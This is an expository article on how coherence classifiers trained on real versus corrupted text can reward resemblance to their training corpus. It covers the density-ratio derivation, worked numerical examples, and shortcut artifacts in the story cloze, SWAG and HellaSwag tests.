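# Why a learned coherence classifier can reward text that merely resembles its training data

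## What a coherence classifier is and how it scores generated text

A coherence classifier is a machine-learning model that learns to separate real texts from texts that researchers have deliberately damaged, for instance by putting the sentences in the wrong order. People who build text generators run the classifier over a generator's output and report the average score as a measure of how coherent that output is. This costs little and needs no human readers. But if the real texts come from the training corpus, the collection of texts the generators learned from, the classifier may give a text a high score simply for resembling that corpus.

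Suppose two generators have learned from a corpus of simple stories about birthdays and pets. One writes more stock stories of the same kind. The other, because of different settings or later training, writes odd stories that still hold together. A classifier trained on the stock stories scores a thousand outputs from each, and the average is 0.9 for the stock generator and 0.6 for the odd one. The odd generator may be less coherent, or its stories may score lower only because the classifier's training data included no coherent stories about anything odd. The averages fit both explanations equally well, so deciding between them requires evidence from outside the classifier.

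### Coherence, fluency, predictability and convention

Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together in topic, order, cause and consistency, as a reader would judge it. Local coherence concerns neighbouring sentences, and Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, describe it as relatedness at the level of sentence-to-sentence transitions. Global coherence concerns the whole text, including whether the ending is consistent with the beginning. A text needs local coherence to be globally coherent, but each sentence can follow from the last while the text as a whole contradicts itself.

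Fluency is a property of individual sentences. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on text generation, gave its human raters separate instructions for coherence and fluency. The instructions described a coherent story as one that stays on topic with a consistent plot, and a fluent story as one written in natural, grammatical English, whether simple or complex. Yang and Jin's survey of story evaluation, *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), likewise notes that judgements of coherence usually ignore grammar and spelling errors.

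Predictability is how probable a text is under a language model. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which is low when the model finds each next word easy to guess. Predictability and coherence are related. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), language models read the same sentence after a story that it fits and after a story that it contradicts, and every model found the sentence less likely in the incoherent case. That comparison holds the sentence fixed, though. Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Neural Net Models of Open-domain Discourse Coherence*, pointed out that a sentence without rare words tends to be probable whatever comes before it. They corrected for this by subtracting the probability that the sentence has on its own:

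coherence(s₁, s₂) = log p(s₂ | s₁) − log p(s₂)

What remains is how much the sentence s₁ helps in predicting the sentence s₂. (Their full score does this in both directions and divides by sentence length.)

Incoherent text can also be easy to predict. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) damaged passages in nine ways and measured how far various metrics moved, in units of the ordinary variation between samples of human text. One metric was perplexity under GPT-2, which measures how poorly that older language model predicts a text. It moved by 46.9 when they shuffled the words but by only 1.1 when they planted contradictions, less than the 1.4 for a harmless paraphrase. Predictability is therefore likely to be a spurious correlate, a property that tracks quality in one test set but not in general.

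Conventional text has content, wording and order that are common in the training corpus; unusual text is the opposite. Definitions of coherence sometimes include convention. University lecture slides by Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, describe global coherence as following the conventions of a genre, such as recurring plots in stories. By that definition, an odd plot makes a story less coherent. If coherence instead means that a reader finds that the parts fit together, a story with an odd plot can still be fully coherent.

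Two invented stories show the difference. The first is unusual and coherent:

> The lighthouse keeper paid his rent in moths. His landlord, who was blind, kept them in a drum and judged the payment by the sound. In March the drum was silent, so the keeper still owed him for March.

The second is conventional and incoherent:

> Anna wanted a puppy for her birthday. Her dad took her to the shelter. There were no dogs left, so they went home with nothing. The puppy slept on her bed that night. Anna loved her new puppy.

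Every sentence about Anna could come from a corpus of children's stories, and the story stays on topic. Its flaw is that it states a fact and then continues as if that fact weren't true.

### From real texts to a ranking of generators

*UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) fully describes a scorer of this type, built by the usual steps. The paper presents it as a measure of a story's overall quality, of which coherence is a large part.

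The classifier's builder first collects real texts and labels them 1. One of Guan and Huang's two sources was ROCStories, a set of 98,161 five-sentence stories about everyday life.

The corrupted examples carry the label 0. Guan and Huang made them from the human stories by repeating words or sentences, replacing them with others, reordering sentences, and adding or removing negations. Half of the corrupted stories received one kind of damage, and the rest received two to four. In one example, a jogger who "felt good and energetic" becomes one who felt bad and energetic. Guan and Huang based these kinds of damage on a study of 381 unreasonable stories written by actual generators, in which annotators found conflicting logic in 67.5% and poor coherence in 56.2%. They did not use such machine-written stories as the negative class because a classifier trained that way easily overfits to the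 quirks of particular generators.

The third step is training. The builder takes a pretrained encoder, a network such as BERT that has already learned from large amounts of general text to turn a passage into a list of numbers, v. A small added layer turns v into a single value between 0 and 1:

ŷ = sigmoid(w · v + b)

Fine-tuning then adjusts the encoder and the added weights w and b so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss, where y is the true label:

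loss = −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

A real story scored 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one scored 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. Guan and Huang also trained their model to reconstruct the original story from the damaged one, which improved the results further.

After training, the builder gives the classifier a generated story and reads its output, ŷ, which Guan and Huang interpret as the probability that a human wrote the story. This output reflects a density ratio, or how much more probable the text is among the real examples than among the corrupted ones. The formula has no term for coherence, so calling ŷ a coherence score is an interpretation that depends on what distinguishes the two classes.

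Some scorers work on pairs of sentences instead of whole stories. For *RoViST*, a set of metrics for stories about photographs, Wang, Han and Poon (2022) fine-tuned an encoder to distinguish neighbouring sentences in their true order from the same two sentences swapped. They then averaged the resulting probabilities over each story. Part of the encoder's training text came from VIST, the dataset also used to train the generators they scored.

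Last, the researcher makes a system-level comparison by averaging the scores of each generator's outputs and ranking the generators by their averages. A generator whose stories all score 0.7 ties with one whose stories score 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half. The average also doesn't show whether the low scores went to incoherent stories or to coherent but unusual ones.

### Why stories needed a metric without references

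Older automatic metrics compare a generated text with a reference, a human-written answer to the same prompt. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the words and phrases the two texts share. This works tolerably when the input largely determines the output, but a story prompt allows many different continuations. In an example from Guan and Huang, the prompt is "Jack was at the bar" and the reference is about a lost phone. One generated story, in which Jack drinks too much, passes out and wakes to find his money gone, makes sense but shares little with the reference, and its BLEU score is 0.14. A muddled story, in which the bartender tells Jack to leave and Jack then starts drinking, scores 0.20. UNION scores the sensible story 1.00 and the muddled one 0.00.

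A reference-free metric scores text without comparing it to a human-written answer. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) survey these metrics in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. Checking the output against the input works well for translation but poorly for stories, because a story has to add things that the prompt doesn't mention. Training on human ratings would suit stories better, but collecting many ratings is expensive. Corrupting existing text provides free labels, with the original counted as good and the damaged copy as bad. Ito and colleagues classify these labels as pseudo-judgments and warn that they are likely to differ from actual evaluators' judgments.

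### The shuffling test and the move to neural classifiers

Learning from damaged text is older than the neural scorers. Barzilay and Lapata trained and tested their model on documents paired with copies whose sentences had been randomly reordered. The model had to rank the original above the shuffled copy, which guessing would do half the time. The test depends on the original order being coherent, but it yields large amounts of data without annotation, and it became a standard task in the field.

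Barzilay and Lapata's model recorded whether each person or thing in a text appeared in each sentence and in what grammatical role, and learned which patterns of appearance mark coherent writing. Given pairs of an original text and a shuffled version, it ranked the original first in 87.2% of pairs for news reports about earthquakes and 90.4% for aviation accident reports. Accuracy fell to 67.0% when the model was trained on earthquakes and tested on accidents, and to 69.7% in the opposite direction. Barzilay and Lapata found the drop puzzling, because the model didn't use particular words, and they attributed it to the patterns reflecting style and genre as well as coherence. A rival model learned the typical order of topics within a domain. After training on earthquakes, it ranked the original accident report first in only 31.7% of pairs, which is worse than chance, because it had learned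 the conventions of earthquake reports.

Barzilay and Lapata also conceded that the faults in shuffled text only partly resemble those in machine-written text, so they ran a second experiment using 177 volunteers' ratings of how coherent summaries were.

Li and Jurafsky extended a neural network model that Jiwei Li and Eduard Hovy had published in 2014. They trained the classifier on short windows of consecutive sentences from real articles as positive examples, and made negative examples by randomly replacing the middle sentence. On Barzilay and Lapata's two collections it averaged 96%, against 92% for the 2014 model, and Li and Jurafsky declared the traditional test "completely solvable". On Wikipedia paragraphs, which cover all subjects, the same kind of classifier did only slightly better than the 2008 approach, while the best of their generative models reached 87.3%. They attributed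 the classifier's weaker result to its negative examples, because random replacements can cover a fair share of the possible errors in a narrow domain but only a tiny share in an open one.

### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now do much of this work with LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to rate or compare texts. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), the judge scores coherence from 1 to 10, using a prompt that describes each step of the scale, from a completely disjointed story to one with clear causes and effects. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) uses a judge to rate complete stories on six dimensions, with coherence as the main check that a new method has not made the writing worse. However, *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* found that language models do not recognise incoherence robustly. A judge may also share training text or a training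 signal with the models or the metric under test, in which case it is not a held-out judge.

Other researchers compare whole corpora. Liu and colleagues' metric, CHORD, passes a set of generated texts and a set of human texts through a language model with a prompt about coherence, takes the model's internal representation of each text, and measures the distance between the two sets. It distinguished all nine kinds of damage from harmless paraphrase. MAUVE, an earlier metric of the same family, barely distinguished contradictions from paraphrases when it used GPT-2's representations, changing by 27.6 for the former and 27.3 for the latter. CHORD's result is good evidence that it is sensitive to coherence, but its score is still a distance from a chosen set of human texts and so depends on which texts are chosen.

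The older methods are still used alongside these. *Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives* (2026) averages scores over neighbouring sentences and tests its models on shuffled stories and random sentence pairs, much as researchers did a decade earlier. *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives* (2025) applies the shuffling test without special training, using a language model's likelihoods as the score. *Narrative-UFET* (2026) uses an LLM judge and also measures coherence as the similarity between BERT's representations of sentences, though a story that only repeated one sentence would get a perfect similarity score.

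### Human stories are less predictable and score higher on discourse measures

Confusing coherence with predictability can do harm because a coherent story can be unpredictable. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) concludes that human narrative is both less predictable and more cohesive than text from language models. The evidence comes from an experiment that Lappin co-authored, which *Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports in full.

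They took 60 image sequences for which people had already written stories, and had five models write stories for the same images from nearly the same instructions. Five automatic measures went into a coherence score:

- how strongly the story concentrates on a few recurring people and things
- how varied the relations between neighbouring segments are (cause, contrast, sequence in time and so on)
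- how often the topic changes
- how steadily characters persist
- how closely the characters and other content in the text match the images

The human stories averaged 0.50. Each model's stories averaged significantly less, from 0.32 to 0.46. Ilinykh and colleagues then measured the perplexity of the same stories under three of the models.

| Model computing the perplexity | Human stories | Model-written stories (range of averages) |
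|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 13.58 | 3.12–4.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.98 | 1.83–18.04 |
| InternVL3 | 11.44 | 2.41–5.93 |

Ranking by predictability would have put the human stories last under all three models, while the coherence score put them first.

The finding that the human stories are less predictable looks solid, though their shorter length might explain part of the gap. They averaged 76 words against 177 for the models' stories, and a short text gives a language model less context to predict from. When Ilinykh and colleagues collected new human stories with a more detailed prompt, the averages were 165 and 203 words, and the human stories' perplexity was still above the models' range in every case.

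The finding about coherence is weaker. It rests on automatic measures, without readers' ratings, and one measure is debatable because frequent changes of topic raise the score, whereas Barzilay and Lapata start from the intuition that abrupt changes of topic make a text less coherent. Without that measure, the average of the reported means is 0.52 for the humans and 0.50 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored higher than the humans on matching characters to the images. On a second version of the score, which penalises uneven results across the five measures, the humans' lead over GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL was not statistically significant. Read cautiously, the results suggest that the human stories were much harder to predict than the models' and, on these measures, at least as coherent.

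## What the training objective makes the score measure

For an idealised coherence classifier, the score that minimises the training loss depends only on how common a text is in each of the two classes. The loss therefore does not reward coherence itself, which is what people who train these classifiers hope the score will follow.

### The score of an ideal classifier

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x among the real texts and q(x) its probability among the corrupted examples, with equal numbers of each in training. Write D(x) for the classifier's score, the ŷ of the cross-entropy formula. On average, x adds this amount to the loss:

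−½ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))]

Suppose the classifier is flexible enough to give each text its own score without changing the score of any other. Training can then minimise each contribution separately. The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, which means p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and solving for D(x) gives

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is the share of real texts among all the training texts of that kind. If a certain kind of story turns up 90 times among the real texts and 6 times among the corrupted ones, its best score is 90/96, or about 0.94. The logit, which is the number that goes into the sigmoid, becomes the logarithm of the density ratio:

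log [D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log [p(x) / q(x)]

Training on unequal numbers of real and corrupted texts shifts every logit by the same constant. The ranking of individual texts stays the same, but the ranking of generators by their average scores can change.

The training objective has no separate term for coherence, so a coherent text gets a high score only if texts like it are more common among the real texts than among the corrupted ones.

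The result comes from research on estimating probability distributions. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, learned the distribution behind a set of data, such as natural images, by training a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise. Their longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), shows that minimising the cross-entropy yields an estimate of the log density ratio of data to noise. Anyone who knows the noise distribution can then work out the data distribution. So the procedure that produces a coherence classifier is also an established way to learn how probable things are in a dataset. The builder of a coherence classifier chooses noise that they hope differs from the data only in coherence.

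In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved the same formula for a classifier whose negative class is the output of a generator. They trained the classifier to distinguish that output from the training data, and the generator to fool the classifier. If the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly, the optimal classifier gives every output a score of ½, whether the output is good or bad.

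Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the formula to evaluate text generators in *Distributional Discrepancy*. They trained a text classifier on equal numbers of real and generated sentences and used its accuracy, a, to estimate the distance between the two distributions. The distance is 2a − 1, so it is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right. They rate a generator higher the closer its output comes to the real sentences, and they named their metric after this distance. A coherence classifier relies on the same formula, with corrupted texts in place of generated ones, but researchers report the result as coherence.

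### A constructed example in which the less coherent model wins

The following example uses invented numbers. It divides all texts into four kinds and assumes that the classifier gives all texts of a kind the same score.

| Kind of text | Share of real texts (p) | Share of corrupted examples (q) | Score p/(p + q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, coherent | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Unusual, coherent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
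| Conventional, incoherent | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Unusual, incoherent | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Unusual texts make up 3% of the real texts but 39% of the corrupted ones. That could easily happen when the corruption inserts sentences from other stories, because this combines subjects that rarely appear together in the corpus. A tenth of the corrupted texts are still coherent, because some changes don't affect coherence, such as swapping two sentences whose order doesn't matter.

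Model A writes only conventional texts, and 80% of them are coherent. Its coherent texts average 0.94 and its incoherent ones 0.11, so its average score is 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.11 = 0.77. Model B writes equal numbers of conventional and unusual texts, and 95% of each kind are coherent. Its conventional texts average 0.90 and its unusual ones 0.32, so its average score is 0.61. Model A scores higher even though it produces four times as many incoherent texts. If model B stayed 95% coherent, it would score lower than model A whenever unusual texts made up more than about 21% of its output.

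The classifier in this example works very well on single texts. Every coherent text scores higher than every incoherent one, since even the unusual coherent texts score 0.33, while the conventional incoherent ones score 0.11. Counting the outputs that score above 0.2 would therefore give the right answer, 80% for model A and 95% for model B. But a researcher who has only the scores can't tell that 0.2 is the right threshold. With the more natural threshold of 0.5, the counts are 80% and 47.5%, and model A again scores higher.

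Splitting the density ratio into two factors shows where the error comes from. If c stands for the text's status as coherent or incoherent, then

p(x)/q(x) = [p(c)/q(c)] × [p(x | c)/q(x | c)]

The first factor measures how much more common coherent texts are among the real texts than in the other class, and it is 0.92/0.10 = 9.2 for every coherent text. The second compares the content of the two classes among texts of equal coherence. It is 1.63 for conventional coherent texts and 0.054 for unusual ones, which is low enough to cancel the advantage of coherence. If the second factor were 1 for all texts, every coherent text would score 0.90 and every incoherent one 0.08. Model A would then average 0.74 and model B 0.86, which is the correct order.

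A text's score is lowered when texts like it are rarer among the real texts than among the corrupted ones, so being rare in the corpus doesn't by itself lower the score. If unusual coherent texts made up 0.1% of the corrupted examples instead of 4%, they would score 0.95.

It also follows that the highest scores need not go to the texts most typical of the corpus. Classifiers used to choose training data for language models provide good evidence of this. Developers train such a classifier to tell a small, high-quality set of documents from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages with the highest scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, start from the same formula and test what it implies by training language models on pages that passed increasingly strict filters. If the top-scoring pages resembled the high-quality set, stricter filters should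 have produced models that predicted that set better. For two of the high-quality sets, the strictest filters instead produced models that predicted the set worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

To find out why, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one high-quality set into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, predictions kept improving for the top-scoring documents and became much worse for the lowest-scoring ones. The filter was selecting pages similar to the part of the high-quality set that was least like the web. By the same reasoning, a coherence classifier should favour the real stories that are least like damaged ones. Some coherent stories from its own training corpus can score badly, as the unusual 2% do in the example.

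Other learned quality filters can give a text a higher score when mainly its presentation has changed. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information. Three filters that rate educational value from 0 to 5 gave the originals an average of about 1.2 and the rewritten pages 1.5 to 1.6. The evidence is indirect because these filters learned from a language model's ratings, not from a contrast between two sets of texts. The rewriting will also have introduced some errors.

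### Shuffled texts make the content cancel

A good objection to the constructed example is that it depends on corrupted texts that differ from the real ones in content. A careful builder can avoid that difference by using only shuffled copies of the real texts, so that both classes contain exactly the same sentences. A story about a lighthouse keeper who pays his rent in moths would then appear in both classes, and the classifier couldn't learn to count the moths against it.

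The formula bears this out. Treat a text as a set of n sentences, S, in an order, o. Its probability among the real texts is p(S) × p(o | S), the probability of those sentences multiplied by the probability of that order given the sentences. Shuffling keeps the sentences and makes each of the n! possible orders equally likely, so the probability among the corrupted examples is p(S) × 1/n!. Dividing one by the other removes p(S):

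p(x)/q(x) = n! × p(o | S)

The shuffling test leaves only differences in order, and order has a lot to do with coherence. This is an improvement, and it explains why the test has lasted so long.

But p(o | S) is still a probability in the training corpus, so resemblance to the corpus comes back through the order. Five sentences have 120 possible orders. If an order has a probability of 0.5 in the corpus, the ratio is 60 and the score is 60/61, or 0.98. Now suppose that writers in this corpus tell the same events as a flashback only once in 200 times. The ratio for the flashback is 120 × 0.005 = 0.6, and its score is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The classifier would therefore rate it as more likely to be a shuffled text than a real one, even if readers had no trouble following it. (These figures assume that the original order is among the possible shuffles. If the builder leaves it out, the scores become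 0.99 and 0.37.)

Here too, the average score can rank a less coherent generator higher. In another invented case, one generator writes only coherent stories, tells 30% of them as flashbacks, and averages 0.80. A second uses the usual order for 85% of its stories, jumbles the other 15% into orders with a probability of 0.0001, and averages 0.84.

The formula is even simpler for classifiers that, like the one in *RoViST*, compare two neighbouring sentences with the same two sentences swapped. The corrupted version of each order is always the other order, so the two probabilities add up to p(S), and the optimal score is p(o | S), the probability of order o given the two sentences. *Go Back in Time* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a suitable example. In the usual order, John loses consciousness as the ambulance arrives and then wakes up in hospital. In the flashback, he wakes up in hospital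 and the next sentence goes back to the ambulance. If nine in ten such pairs in the corpus follow the order of events, the flashback scores 0.1.

### How much of a story's order is convention

The order of sentences in a real corpus reflects both logic and habit. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016), which introduced ROCStories, describes a test in which five people put each of 50 randomly chosen stories back in order after the sentences were shuffled. They restored the original order exactly in 82.4% of the 250 attempts. For 50 stories by the most reliable writers, the figure was 95.2%. So the order of the sentences in these stories is usually fairly clear, and an ideal classifier would score most of the originals close to 1.

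Mostafazadeh and colleagues see two reasons for this. The first is knowledge of causes and time, for instance that people lose a phone before they search for it. The second is the natural way of telling a story, which introduces the characters at the start and concludes at the end. In line with the second reason, people placed the first and last sentences of the random stories correctly about 96% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% for the three in between. A reader would count the first reason as coherence, but the second is at least partly convention, and p(o | S) doesn't separate them.

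Language models seem to follow chronological order more closely than people do. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which neighbouring events in human texts appeared in chronological order 60–70% of the time. In stories from ordinary language models, they found a figure above 80%. A classifier that rewards the most common order would tend to reward this habit too. Li and Jurafsky, whose coherence score comes from models that predict one sentence from another, suggest that their model had picked up "the general preference of natural text for temporal order". Two sentences about George Washington scored 1.48 when his election came before his work in government and 0.72 the other way round.

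The best evidence that an unusual order can be coherent comes from Gangal, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *NAREOR*. They asked people to retell stories from ROCStories in a different order while keeping the plot. Raters gave the originals 4.0 out of 5 for coherence and the retold versions 3.72, but found the retold versions more interesting. Gangal and colleagues also trained a model on part of ROCStories to put shuffled sentences back in order. Its Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order, fell from 0.75 on the originals to 0.03 on the retold stories. The model put only 21.9% of the retold stories' sentences in the right place, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

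Like a coherence classifier, this model has to judge which order is likely for a given set of sentences, though it was built for a different task. Readers found the retold stories slightly less coherent, while the model lost nearly all its ability to recognise the order. Part of the small loss in coherence may come from the writing, since the retold stories also scored lower for fluency.

The retold stories complicate the flashback calculation because a good flashback changes the wording of sentences as well as their order. The people who rewrote the stories changed the tense of at least one sentence in 64% of them, and changed or added an expression of time in 85.5%. In one story, the sentence "He had just bought the SUV" comes after a man takes his damaged car to be repaired. Readers can tell from the word "had" that the story is going back in time. Given sentences with such signals, the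 flashback may be the most probable order, and an ideal classifier with enough flashbacks in its training data would score it highly. The 0.005 figure is therefore more realistic for flashbacks without clear signals. If the corpus has hardly any flashbacks, the classifier has few examples from which to learn what the signals mean.

### Replacing sentences at random

A partial cancellation also occurs when the builder replaces a sentence with a random one from the corpus. The real class pairs a context c with the sentence s that follows it, and the corrupted class pairs the same context with a sentence drawn at random. The ratio is p(s | c)/p(s), and the logarithm of this ratio is Li and Jurafsky's coherence formula. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) derives the same ratio for a model that has to pick the true continuation from among several random sentences.

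This ratio is fairer to unusual texts than the raw probability. A sentence about a silent drum is rare in any corpus, but it is far more likely after a sentence about moths in a drum than elsewhere, so its ratio could be high. However, p(s | c) still describes which continuations are common in the corpus. In Li and Jurafsky's version of the score, "Mary ate some apples" gets 2.03 when followed by "She likes apples", 0.27 when followed by "She likes pears", and −1.35 when followed by "She likes Paris". The low score for Paris seems right, because Paris has nothing to do with the apples. The gap between apples and pears is harder to justify. A reader may find the pears slightly abrupt, but the score probably also reflects how often texts repeat a word they have just used.

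Many classifiers learn from several kinds of damage at once. Guan and Huang's UNION also repeats sentences and adds or removes negations, which produces sentences that nobody wrote. Neither cancellation is then exact, and training rewards the classifier for using any remaining differences between the classes.

### Texts unlike anything in either class

The formula for the best score is undefined for a text that never occurs in either class, because p(x) and q(x) are both zero and 0/0 has no value. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the classifier does not need to be defined for such texts, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), which covers the same networks, describes the classifier's behaviour there as undefined. Similarly, Gutmann and Hyvärinen point out that the classifier can't be used to estimate how probable the data are where there are no noise samples. In their example,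 the data are all positive numbers and the noise is all negative.

Training uses a limited number of examples. If none of them resembles the lighthouse story, the data do not determine its score, even if every text has some tiny probability of appearing. The score then depends on how the network extrapolates.

A second invented example shows how much classifiers can differ under the same training objective. Suppose a classifier uses two features, each either +1 or −1. One records whether the content is familiar, and the other whether the text is consistent. In training, every real text is both familiar and consistent, and every corrupted text is neither. The table gives the scores for three possible classifiers.

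| Formula for the logit | Real texts | Corrupted texts | New text, odd but consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × familiarity | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 × consistency | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 × familiarity + 1.5 × consistency | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

All three have the same loss on every training text, so the training data don't favor any of them. Which one training produces depends on other choices. For instance, if the builder adds a penalty on the squares of the weights, a common way to limit overfitting, the third has the lowest total loss. A generator that writes odd but consistent stories could therefore get a nearly perfect, terrible or middling score, depending on a setting unrelated to coherence.

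### Where real classifiers depart from the ideal

The derivation describes a classifier with unlimited data and flexibility, and real classifiers can fall far short of that. Cai and colleagues measured the gap in one experiment by using sentences written by GPT-2 as the "real" texts. Because GPT-2's probabilities are available, they could compute the true distance between its distribution and each generator's. For the ten generators they tested, these distances were between 0.935 and 0.994, so an ideal classifier would have been right at least 97% of the time. Theirs was right only 60% to 72% of the time.

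Even a weak classifier can track how closely a generator's output matches a set of texts. Cai and colleagues trained a new classifier for each generator, and the estimated distances ranked all ten generators correctly.

Estimating the ratio is harder when the two classes are very different. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, describe accurate estimation in such cases as a long-standing challenge. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's intuitive explanation is that the classification may be so easy that the system doesn't have to learn much about the structure of the data. They recommend noise that resembles the data in some respects. A coherence classifier trained on crudely damaged text may therefore learn very little about coherence, even if its accuracy is excellent.

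Pretraining may make a classifier less likely to reward mere resemblance to its training data. The derivation assumes that the classifier learns only from the two classes, but a pretrained encoder such as BERT has already learned from other text. Li and Jurafsky's results suggest that learning to predict a lot of varied text can teach a model something about how sentences fit together. The predictive models that beat their classifier on Wikipedia had 30 million sentences to learn from. On the small collections of accident and earthquake reports, the best of them averaged only 85%, well below the classifier.

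A pretrained encoder might therefore represent the lighthouse story as consistent although the classifier's own training data contains nothing like it. Fine-tuning could then produce something close to the second classifier in the table, which scores the story at 0.95. But where familiarity separates the classes as well as consistency does, using consistency doesn't lower the training loss any further, so the first classifier is just as possible. Only tests on unusual, coherent texts can show which of the two a particular coherence classifier resembles.

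## How artificial incoherent examples let the classifier take shortcuts

A classifier can lower its training loss with any feature that separates real texts from corrupted ones, and corrupting a text often creates such a feature. A program that repeats a word or moves a sentence leaves traces that are much easier to detect than incoherence. If one of these traces separates most of the examples, learning to detect it removes most of the loss, leaving little training signal for learning anything harder.

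*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines such traces. An attribute a is an artifact for the label y if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data, so knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. For instance, if half of all training texts are corrupted but 80% of the texts with a doubled word are, doubled words are an artifact. The definition is broad enough to include coherence itself. An attribute becomes a harmful shortcut when it predicts the label in training but not in the texts that the classifier scores later. A model may use only some of the artifacts in its training data, so finding one doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

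### The story cloze test

Some of the clearest evidence that a coherence label can depend on style comes from the story cloze test, in which people wrote the incoherent examples. A system reads the first four sentences of a five-sentence story and chooses between two endings. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, showed that a model can do well on this test without deeper understanding of the story. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), a version of the paper that introduced ROCStories, had stated that any model that does well is "demonstrating some level of deeper story understanding".

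The test was carefully designed. Paid workers each read the first four sentences of an existing story and wrote a right and a wrong ending. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and make sense when read alone. The test included only stories that other workers rated coherent with the right ending and neutral with the wrong one. Because the same person wrote both endings, differences between writers couldn't reveal which was right. Nine baseline methods scored close to chance.

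In one of the stories, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him more. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance." The wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected."

Schwartz and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum of features through a sigmoid, on 3,366 endings without the stories they belonged to. Its features were the number of words, sequences of four characters, and sequences of one to five words in which a part-of-speech label replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong endings 8.47. Right endings also contained more adjectives and more uses of "and", while wrong endings more often started with a name, ended with a noun or contained an "-ing" verb. Each sign is weak,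 but the classifier adds many of them together. The wrong ending about John, for example, starts with a name and contains "being", but it also ends in "-ed", a sign of a right ending.

The classifier labeled 64.5% of individual endings correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For the story cloze test itself, Schwartz and colleagues in effect chose the ending in each pair to which the classifier gave the higher probability of being right. This method was 72.4% accurate without using the stories, only 2.3 points below the best system of the time.

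They also trained a language model on ROCStories and gave it the first four sentences of each story. It chose the ending whose probability the story raised the most, which is the same idea as Li and Jurafsky's coherence formula. This method was designed to measure the fit between story and ending, but it reached only 67.7%, less than the method that couldn't measure that fit. Combining the two gave 75.2%, a new record.

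Whether an ending is coherent depends on what comes before it. The ending in which the girl finds something charming fits John's story but would be baffling after a story about a broken boiler. A classifier can't check this fit without the story, so its 22 points above chance must come from how people write when they have to produce a wrong ending. Some of this may be content rather than style, because four-character sequences include pieces of words such as "hates", which was more common in wrong endings. A coherence classifier trained on these endings could therefore reach respectable accuracy without learning anything about coherence.

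Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018) later found similar evidence in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*. Their simple neural network came close to the best results, and it was more accurate when given only the last of the four sentences than when given all of them.

Careful instructions may reduce the problem. People writing examples for COPA, an older test of everyday reasoning, had to be as brief as possible and avoid names and slang. The classifier of Schwartz and colleagues reached only 53.2% on COPA, though they note that the smaller dataset might explain part of this.

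### Wrong endings from a language model

A similar problem arose when a machine wrote the wrong answers. SWAG, a test from 2018, gives a caption from a video and four possible next sentences. People wrote the right answers and a language model generated the wrong ones. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) identified this difference as a possible confound, and Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) measured its effect on BERT in *HellaSwag*. BERT chose correctly 86.7% of the time with the caption and 74.8% without it. When they also scrambled the words within each ending, BERT still chose correctly 60.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With neither context nor sentence structure, BERT was mostly working from vocabulary.

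Zellers and colleagues had tried to prevent this in SWAG with adversarial filtering. They trained classifiers to tell human endings from generated ones, replaced the generated endings that were easy to spot with harder candidates, and repeated the process until the classifiers' accuracy stopped falling. SWAG was hard for the models of the time but not for BERT. Zellers and colleagues then built HellaSwag with a better generator and with BERT as the filter. BERT's accuracy on HellaSwag was 47.3%, compared with 95.6% for people.

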